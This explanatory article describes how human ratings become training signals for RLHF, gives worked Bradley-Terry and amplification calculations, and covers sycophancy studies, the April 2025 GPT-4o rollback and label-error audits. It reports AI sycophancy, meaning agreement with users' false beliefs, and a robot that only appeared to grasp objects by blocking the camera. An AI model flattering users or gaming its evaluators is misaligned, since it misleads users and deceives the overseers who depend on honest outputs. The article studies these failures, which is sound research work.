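# When a trained model exposes flaws in the human process that produced its training signal

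## How does human judgment become a training signal, and where can it go wrong?

Many machine-learning models learn what counts as a good output from human judgments. People label photographs, score essays, diagnose patients or choose the better of two answers, and a model trained on records of these judgments learns to imitate them. The records are the model's *training signal*, and the people, instructions, incentives and institutions that produce them are the signal's *generating process*. When such a model goes wrong, the fault may lie in the model, the records or the process that produced them, and fixing one may not fix the others.

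In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. It pays raters to read two draft answers to each question and pick the more helpful one, allowing forty seconds per pair. One customer asks how much ibuprofen to take for a bad back. The first draft gives a dose. In the second, the assistant asks whether the customer has kidney disease before giving a dose. Most raters pick the first, which looks complete. After training on thousands of choices like this, the assistant gives a dose every time, including to a man with failing kidneys, who takes it. The training ran without fault, and the engineers could prove from the rating records that the assistant does what its raters rewarded.

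### From the concept to the model

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that labelling data is a form of measurement. Somebody defines a concept, builds an instrument to capture it, applies the instrument to particular cases and should then check the results. This view makes the pharmacy's problem easier to locate, because each step can fail separately.

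The chain starts with a concept that someone cares about, here good advice on medicines, and such concepts are loosely defined. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. One word on the rating form then covers several different qualities.

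Next, somebody turns the concept into written instructions, and raters fill the gaps in them from their own habits. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which people ranked replies to users who had brought up self-harm. Some raters favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries.

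Raters and clinicians also judge from what they can see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was trained to grasp objects by having people compare video clips of its attempts. The robot ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

The rater then has to fit the judgment to the options on a form. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined part of a widely used set of preference data (records of which of two or more responses a rater chose) and found pairs in which both responses gave harmful advice, such as a workable way to cheat in exams. The form had no option for "both are bad", so the rater had to choose one, and the record shows a preference where there may have been none. In hospitals there is often no form, and developers use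 a proxy label, a quantity already on file that stands in for the thing they want to predict. For example, the cost of a patient's care may stand in for the patient's need for it.

The last step is training the model. Even if everyone did the earlier steps well, the model may overfit, which means it learns accidental patterns in its training examples that do not hold in new cases.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

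Chatbots commonly learn from human judgment through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method suits goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose between them. About 900 such choices, made in under an hour, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips.

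Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, carried the method over to a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. People wrote model answers to prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Raters ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the team trained a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score.
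3. The language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where step 1 had left it.

About forty contractors supplied the judgments. They had no part in the third step, where the reward model stood in for them.

The reward model has to turn choices into scores, and for this it relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

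P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

The formula can also be reversed to calculate the difference in rewards from the share of raters who prefer A. If that share is p, the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer the pharmacy answer that states a dose to the one that asks about kidneys. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3, so the answer that states a dose should score ln(3), or about 1.10, points more.

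Training pushes the scores towards that gap. For each recorded choice, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). With a gap of 1.10, the penalty is about 0.29 for each of the 75 raters who chose the stated dose and about 1.39 for each of the other 25. Any other gap would give a higher total for these hundred raters. A reward model that fits its data well therefore closely reproduces the raters' preference, but the formula has no term for the reason behind it. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which accounts for slips of attention but not for raters who favour the same answer for the same bad reason.

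RLHF is less central than it was in 2023. Lambert describes it as one part of a longer sequence, alongside imitation of written answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, and much of the feedback now comes from other language models. Even so, Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) lists preference selection among the jobs the company gives to workers on data platforms. When a model does the grading, people still write its instructions. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the prompts for their automated grader.

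### Two kinds of failure

A model can go wrong by learning its training signal poorly or by accurately learning a flawed one. InstructGPT's development illustrates both problems, or at least the conditions for them.

The first problem arose in the second step of training. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers for each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The shuffling caused this, not the raters. The team fixed it by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also improved accuracy on new comparisons.

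The trained reward model predicted its raters' choices 72.4% of the time. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so it could hardly have been expected to do much better. But this figure measures only how well the model learned what the raters chose, and it can be high even if they chose wrongly or answered the wrong question. The team knew that its training rankings differed from what it wanted in some cases. When helpfulness conflicted with other aims, as it does when a user asks for something dangerous, the raters put helpfulness first in the training data. In the final evaluation, the team had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first, saying that this was what it really cared about. In cases of conflict, then, a model that had learned the training rankings perfectly would have fallen short of the standard used in the final evaluation.

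Yeh and colleagues criticize alignment research for concentrating on reward models and algorithms and tending to assume that the data reflect what people truly prefer. Where that assumption fails, a better algorithm will not help much. In the pharmacy's case, it would make matters slightly worse because the assistant would skip the question about kidneys more consistently.

### Three places for a correction

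An online shop might use a model that recommends products based on customers' star ratings. If customers whose parcels arrive late give good kettles one star, the model stops recommending those kettles. The shop can address this in three places.

- A *correction to the model* changes the model, its training objective, its inputs or its prompt, and leaves the collected data and the generating process alone. The shop's engineers could feed in the delivery time of each order, let the model learn how much a delay lowers a rating, and then have it predict ratings as though every parcel had come on time.
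- A *correction to the data* relabels, filters or reweights what the shop has already collected. Staff could go through the one-star reviews and remove those that complain only of the courier.
- A *correction to the process* changes how the signal comes about. The shop could ask two questions, one about the product and one about the delivery.

The first two repairs leave the old form in use, so future late parcels will produce the same misleading stars. The third does not by itself correct the ratings already on file. Some repairs change both the data and the process. If raters rate old items again under new instructions, they replace the data, but the change that matters is to the process.

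The cases above had different remedies. OpenAI corrected the process for the grasping robot by adding thick white lines to the picture so that the people judging the robot could estimate depth. Mu and colleagues observe that a fault like the hotline preference often calls for relabelling or new data, both slow and expensive. Their own method corrects the model by adding a second score, computed from written rules about good and bad replies, to the reward model's score.

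Harvey and colleagues argue that correcting labels at scale requires changing the process that produces them. Correcting labels one by one requires someone who already knows the right answers, and a team that knew them all would not have needed raters. The argument is strong for large collections where nobody can say in advance which labels are bad. It is weaker for the shop, where staff can find the faulty reviews because they mention the courier.

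### Why raters can agree and all be wrong

The usual check on a set of labels is whether the raters agree. Social scientists have long measured intangible things such as intelligence and class, and they ask whether each measurement is reliable and valid. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought both questions into the debate on machine learning. A measurement is *reliable* if it gives the same result when repeated, whether by the same rater on another day or by a different rater. It is *valid* if it captures the concept it is meant to capture. Agreement among raters is evidence of reliability.

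Even specialists' ratings can be very unreliable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 for experts' ratings of how well responses kept boundaries. This means that roughly 9% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses, and the rest came from differences between raters and chance. A single label therefore depends more on which expert gave it than on the response.

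A highly reliable measurement may not be valid. If the first two centimetres of a wooden ruler have broken off unnoticed and a hundred people use it to measure a man who is 180 centimetres tall, their readings will vary because their hands shake a little, but they will centre on 182. If a typical reading is one centimetre away from 182, the average of all hundred will typically be only a tenth of a centimetre away from 182, and so still about two centimetres too high. Jacobs and Wallach formally describe each reading as the true value plus an error, and the average approaches the true value provided the errors centre on zero. In their real example, the errors don't centre on zero because both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more. Averaging more profiles will not remove that bias.

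Raters come to share an error in much the same way, because they work from the same instructions, see the same incomplete information and often bring the same assumptions. Harvey and colleagues note that a team can misread a concept together, or interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way, and still score very well on agreement. Asking each rater to judge the same item twice would expose guessing but not a shared error. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass this check, as Ghafouri and colleagues observe, and will still have measured something other than what the designers intended. Researchers also seldom run the check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported one.

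The distinction between random and systematic error also applies to automated graders, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses it to examine language models as judges. For human raters, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens if long hours of distressing material change what people reward. If the shifts differ from rater to rater and centre on zero, they behave like noise, and a larger dataset dilutes them. A lasting shift in one direction remains after averaging and can enter the reward model, even if the raters never influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with much less about people who rank chatbot answers.

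## How does a slight leaning among raters become a marked habit in the model?

Averaging raters' judgments does not remove a bias they share, though that bias may be slight. For example, they might choose the worse kind of answer 55% of the time when they should rarely choose it. A model trained on their choices can end up giving that kind of answer far more than 55% of the time, because reinforcement learning pushes the model toward high-scoring answers rather than matching the raters' percentages. The stronger the optimization, the more a small advantage in score increases how often the model gives that kind of answer.

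The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected. For example, a user writes that muscle probably turns into fat when people stop exercising, and the assistant agrees. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive how far a given leaning in the ratings can move a model towards such answers.

### What training does to the odds

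Take a single question. Before reinforcement learning, the model gives each possible answer y with some probability, π_base(y). RLHF looks for new probabilities that earn a high reward without straying too far from the old ones. In symbols, it maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new, old)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the strength of the training: the larger it is, the less the model pays for moving away from where it started. (Many other papers use the same letter for the penalty itself, so that a large β means gentle training.)

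This problem has an exact solution:

π_new(y) = π_base(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of answer y, and Z is the average of e^(β × r) over the old model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential function of its reward. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution, and the derivation assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data.

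From the solution it is a short step to the paper's first theorem. Let g be any feature of an answer that one can put a number on, such as 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The new average of g is the old average of g × e^(β × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves

change in g = Cov(g, e^(β × r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the old model's answers. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So a behaviour becomes more common if, among the answers the model already gives, those that show the behaviour tend to have the higher exponentiated reward. It makes no difference why they have it.

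Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choosing between an answer that agrees and one that corrects the user pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer should score ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, more. Suppose also that this is the only difference in reward between any two answers, and that the model agreed with the user 30% of the time before training. Its odds of agreeing were then 30 to 70, or 0.43, and training multiplies them by e^(0.2 × β).

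At β = 1 the factor is 1.22, and the model's rate of agreement with the false belief rises from 30% to about 34%. At β = 5 the factor is 2.7 and agreement reaches 54%. At β = 10 the factor is 7.4 and agreement reaches about 76%. The ratings are the same in all three cases. Whether β = 10 counts as strong training depends on the scale of the rewards, because the formula uses only the product of β and the reward.

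The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief before training. A model that did so only 1% of the time would reach about 7% at β = 10. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the change contains the factor p × (1 − p), where p is the old rate, and this factor is small when p is near 0 or 1. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training hardly changes a model that is already sure of the facts regardless of what the user believes.

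### Averages and rare exceptions

The condition becomes simpler when training is weak, meaning that β is small. Then e^(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, so the change in a behaviour is roughly β times its covariance with the reward itself. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the direction of change then depends only on average rewards. Agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, which is the *mean-gap condition*. In the example, at β = 1, the approximation gives a rise of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 4.2 percentage points, compared with the exact figure of 4.4.

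Strong training can reverse the direction, because the exponential gives great weight to the few highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine correcting answers in ten score 0 and the tenth, an unusually clear explanation, scores 5. The correcting answers average only 0.5, so gentle training favours agreement. By β = 1, the rare excellent corrections outweigh all the other answers, and agreement falls. Likewise, if a few flattering answers are very charming and the rest are dull, strong training can favour agreement even though gentle training reduces it. The average reward gap is a reliable guide to the direction only while the trained model stays close to the original.

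A developer can also use a reward model without any further training, by drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method known as *best-of-N*. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for it. Let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given one. The change in a behaviour is then N times its covariance with U^(N − 1), so a larger N shifts the choice towards whatever is common among the top scores. If agreeing answers always score 0.2 more and nothing else affects the score, four draws raise agreement from 30% to 76%, because the method picks an agreeing answer whenever at least one is drawn. A gap of 0.002 would have the same effect, since only the ranking of the scores matters. In practice, answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so a small gap has less effect.

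### Which leaning counts

The example assumed that every agreeing answer beats every correcting answer 55% of the time. Real ratings vary from pair to pair, and their average can mislead. Shapira and colleagues therefore define rater bias on *mixed pairs*, each with one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same prompt. For each pair, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average the log-odds across pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

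A reward model can score agreement lower even when raters prefer it in most comparisons, because a few answers that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many that raters mildly prefer. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons, and the tenth is so grossly false that it wins only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, which average to about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower.

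The Bradley–Terry formula may also fit badly, in which case a leaning among raters may not carry over to the rewards at all. The paper's bound guarantees that a leaning of 0.2 carries over if all the percentages on mixed pairs lie between 10 and 90 and the reward model's predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average.

Raters who favour agreement will favour a left-wing answer for a left-wing user and a right-wing answer for a right-wing one, so a dataset can be politically balanced and still teach a model to agree with users. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might lean this way because they like answers that support the user and spare them embarrassment, or because they share the user's false belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.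 They offer this as a conjecture and do not test it.

The paper tests how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. It adds either a user's wrong guess ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's own answer to factual questions. For each prompt, it compares 64 answers generated under an instruction to support the user with 64 generated under an instruction to be accurate, scoring them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and this proportion was similar for reward models of very different sizes.

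The sign of the gap also predicted the effect of selection. As N grew, best-of-N raised agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and lowered it on the others. Optimisation therefore made the model more accurate on most of these prompts and did harm on a large minority.

Two features of the test make that minority hard to estimate. The supportive instruction probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and reward models may give higher scores to an encouraging tone regardless of content. Agreement also isn't clearly wrong in some of the prompts, such as one where the question is "What is your favorite color?" and the user guesses blue.

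### Early evidence that raters favour agreement

The theory describes what follows if raters lean towards agreement, but evidence is needed to show whether they do. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the study that most later work cites, found sycophancy in all five of the assistants it tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

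The team then looked for the cause in the ratings. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers, and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Crowdworkers were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

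No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. But a move from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, slightly more than in the worked example.

The reward model trained on these ratings had a less clear effect. Sharma and colleagues tracked three forms of sycophancy: praising work the user likes, shifting an answer towards the user's guess, and repeating the user's mistake. Praise and repeated mistakes increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. But when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, shifted answers and repeated mistakes became rarer. Both results fit the theorem, in which the outcome depends on the answers a model already gives as well as on the rewards. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings cannot have been its only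 source.

A further experiment gave crowdworkers 266 misconceptions, each with an answer that explained the error and an answer that endorsed it. The endorsing answers were strong, since each was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. Because they were judging a stranger's belief rather than their own, their mistakes look more like ignorance than a taste for flattery, though the two would be indistinguishable in the preference data.

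### Agreement with whom, and about what?

Raters in a dataset might prefer agreeable answers only because many of the users were right, and agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study published in October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues set out to separate this explanation from a preference for agreement itself.

Their grader is a language model that first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values or faith, or unverifiable. It then rates the assistant's response on a seven-point scale of agreeableness, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. A response counts as *inappropriate agreement* only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correction. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples,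 and the consensus of five experts on 93% of another 99.

The team ran it on three public preference datasets, keeping the conversations in which the user had made a claim. In the table, "more" is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, and the gap is "more" minus "less".

| Dataset | Who chose | More | Equal | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to judge as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
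| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries, recruited to capture differing values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Raters leaned towards agreeable responses in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but hardly at all in Community Alignment. When two other language models replaced the first as graders, the gaps were in the same direction in all three datasets.

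The split by type of claim shows where the leaning lies. Each figure below is again the gap between "more" and "less".

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
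| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF the pattern is largely reassuring, since raters favoured agreement most where the user was right and much less where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena is more troubling because its largest gap in the table is for invalid claims about morals or other people, where an honest objection would be most useful. In Community Alignment, raters tended to choose the less agreeable response to such claims.

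The user's manner also affected raters' preferences. The gap was about 20% in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when users made valid claims but seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response when users made invalid claims and invited criticism.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because raters generally like flattery. Preferred responses were only slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also penalised the opposite fault, as preferred responses in all three datasets were less likely to contradict a user who was right.

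But those differences of about two points understate the raters' leaning. In at least 80% of pairs, both responses received the same verdict, and a reward model can't learn much about inappropriate agreement from those pairs. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred response agreed inappropriately in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected response did in 6.4%. So when exactly one response agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it about 58% of the time. The same calculation gives 55% for Chatbot Arena and 50% for Community Alignment. These pairs are the closest to the mixed pairs of Shapira and colleagues, and in two of the three datasets the leaning is at least as large as in the worked example.

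The percentages are still only a rough guide to what a model would learn. Raters may have chosen the faulty responses because they were longer or better written. The graders also disagreed, with one flagging 42% of responses as inappropriate agreement and another flagging 31% of the same responses. The team examined the ratings but didn't train a model on them.

The study does change where the fault lies. If most users in a dataset are right, raters can judge every pair well and a model may still learn that agreeing with users is rewarded, then agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. In that case, the problem comes from the mix of cases and how the model generalises, rather than from a mistake about any single pair.

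Community Alignment consists of comparisons, yet its raters show almost no leaning towards inappropriate agreement. If different raters, prompts and instructions can make the leaning nearly vanish, the comparison format can't be the whole explanation. This weakens the argument in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) that sycophancy is built into the question "which is better?" and that no number of comparisons can remove it. Cheng reasons that a single choice has to stand for accuracy, tone, usefulness and much else, and that agreement with the user correlates with perceived quality. Cheng would rather ask raters what is wrong with a response.

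### Sycophancy from other sources

Even if the ratings clearly lean toward sycophancy, a particular model may have learned it elsewhere. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. Most of it was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. Preference training, which came next, raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

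This is strong evidence that preference data was not the main source of the habit in these models, though raters may have contributed to it earlier. Much of the text that the models imitated came from larger models trained on human preferences, so they may have picked up some of the leaning from those models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this. Their result is also consistent with the amplification theorem, which describes how a given reward changes a model from wherever earlier training has left it. In all three model families, they found that a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy was stronger in chosen responses than in rejected ones.

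The rater may also be a language model, and then the leaning can enter through its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took a catalogue of values that AI assistants express in real conversations and picked 20 that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading guide for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

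For each value, the team trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a guide that emphasised the value and one with a guide that emphasised its opposite. The training method generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that the grader scores above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained to emphasise the opposites and 37.89% for a copy trained with a neutral guide. For all 20 values, the copy trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately more often than the copy trained to emphasise its opposite. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points.

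The average difference also grew during training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at step 1,000, as one would expect if optimisation amplifies a fixed leaning in the reward. But the team chose the values because they were likely to have this effect. With 20 values picked at random, some guides increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that an innocent-sounding instruction can produce the habit, but it does not estimate how often real instructions do.

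Sycophancy can also increase after training has ended. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited them to endorse a doubtful claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

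The effect of a long conversation depended on its content. A long exchange about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, while one full of personal details raised it by about 2 points, even when the details belonged to a different person. The users were synthetic, with opinions more uniform and more plainly stated than real people's, so the effects are probably smaller in ordinary use. The training ratings were the same in both conditions, so a developer who saw the increase after adding a memory feature would not find the cause in new preference data.

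### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known public case shows how a leaning in feedback can get past a company's checks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

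OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week the update was withdrawn, attributes the fault to too much weight on short-term feedback. The update was meant to make the model's personality more intuitive, but the company had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy a flattering answer even if a month of such answers would leave them worse off.

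OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

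Changing the weight given to each training signal can make a model more agreeable even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.3 lower than correcting ones on average, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the combined gap is −0.16, and gentle training makes the model less agreeable. If each has half the weight, the gap is +0.05, and the same training makes the model more agreeable. Users do nothing wrong when they press thumbs-up for a pleasant answer. The developer decides how much their approval should count, and OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly.

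Before the release, the company ran its standard evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used in deciding whether to release the model measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. But such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were a poor safeguard against sycophancy. A model that has learned to please the people who give these ratings will also get good ratings from a larger group of users.

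The only warning came from expert testers on staff who had spent time talking to the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none named sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good scores and satisfied users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

How much the thumbs signal contributed is uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this probably amplified the shift, but it does not estimate by how much. Neither account reports training a version of the model without the new signal, which would have tested the signal's effect directly.

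On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI reduced the worst of the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Beyond these corrections to the model, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects feedback and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to hold back a model over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good.

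## What have audits of training and test data found?

OpenAI recognised the fault in its April 2025 update only after release, from the model's behaviour, but developers can also look for faults earlier, in the data. Checking every label in a large dataset by hand is too expensive, so auditors usually use a trained model to flag suspicious ones. This can work even if the model was trained on the same faulty labels, because it learns what the labels of similar items have in common, and an isolated mistake stands out against that pattern.

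### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes such a method, which works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. In a hypothetical example, raters have labeled five of ten photographs as leopards and five as jaguars, and some of the labels may be wrong.

1. The auditors obtain a prediction for each photograph from a model that has not seen its label. They split the photographs into groups, train on all groups but one, predict the labels of the group they left out, and repeat this for every group. A model that had seen the label might simply have memorised it.
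2. They set a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives to that class across the items that carry its label. Suppose the five "leopards" have leopard probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The leopard threshold is then 0.7. If the five "jaguars" have jaguar probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the jaguar threshold is 0.5.
3. They assign each photograph to the class whose threshold it reaches, or to the more probable class if it reaches both. The last "leopard" has a jaguar probability of 0.9, so it is probably a jaguar. The last "jaguar" has a leopard probability of 0.8, so it is probably a leopard. The fourth "jaguar" reaches neither threshold, and they leave it out of the count.
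4. They enter the counts in a table of given labels against likely labels.

| | Likely leopard | Likely jaguar |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "leopard" | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled "jaguar" | 1 | 3 |

5. They scale each row to the number of photographs with that label. The second row adds up to 4 instead of 5, so they multiply it by 1.25. The two cells for suspected errors then hold 1 and 1.25, which puts the estimated error rate at 22.5%, or about two photographs in ten.
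6. Human reviewers look at that many photographs, starting with those where the given label's probability falls furthest below that of the best alternative. In the example, these are the last "leopard" and the last "jaguar".

A simpler rule would flag every photograph for which another class is more probable than the labeled one, including the fourth "jaguar", which has a leopard probability of 0.6. The thresholds keep that photograph from being flagged. The model in the example generally gives leopards high probabilities, so 0.6 is weak evidence that the photograph shows a leopard.

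The method assumes that the risk of a wrong label depends only on the true class. It allows for raters confusing leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but it treats every leopard image as equally likely to be mislabeled.

The table can also expose faults in the list of categories. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", a broader category that includes missiles. They also found two categories for the same garment, the maillot. When two categories mean the same thing, relabelling individual photographs won't help, and somebody has to correct the process by changing the list.

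### Error rates in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten popular image, text and sound datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They concentrated on test sets, which researchers use to rank models and usually assume to be correct. Five online workers compared each flagged item with typical examples of its given class and of the class the method suggested. The team counted an error if fewer than three of the five thought the given label applied. For the two largest datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked a random sample of the flagged items. Seven of the ten datasets appear below.

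| Dataset | Flagged items checked | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

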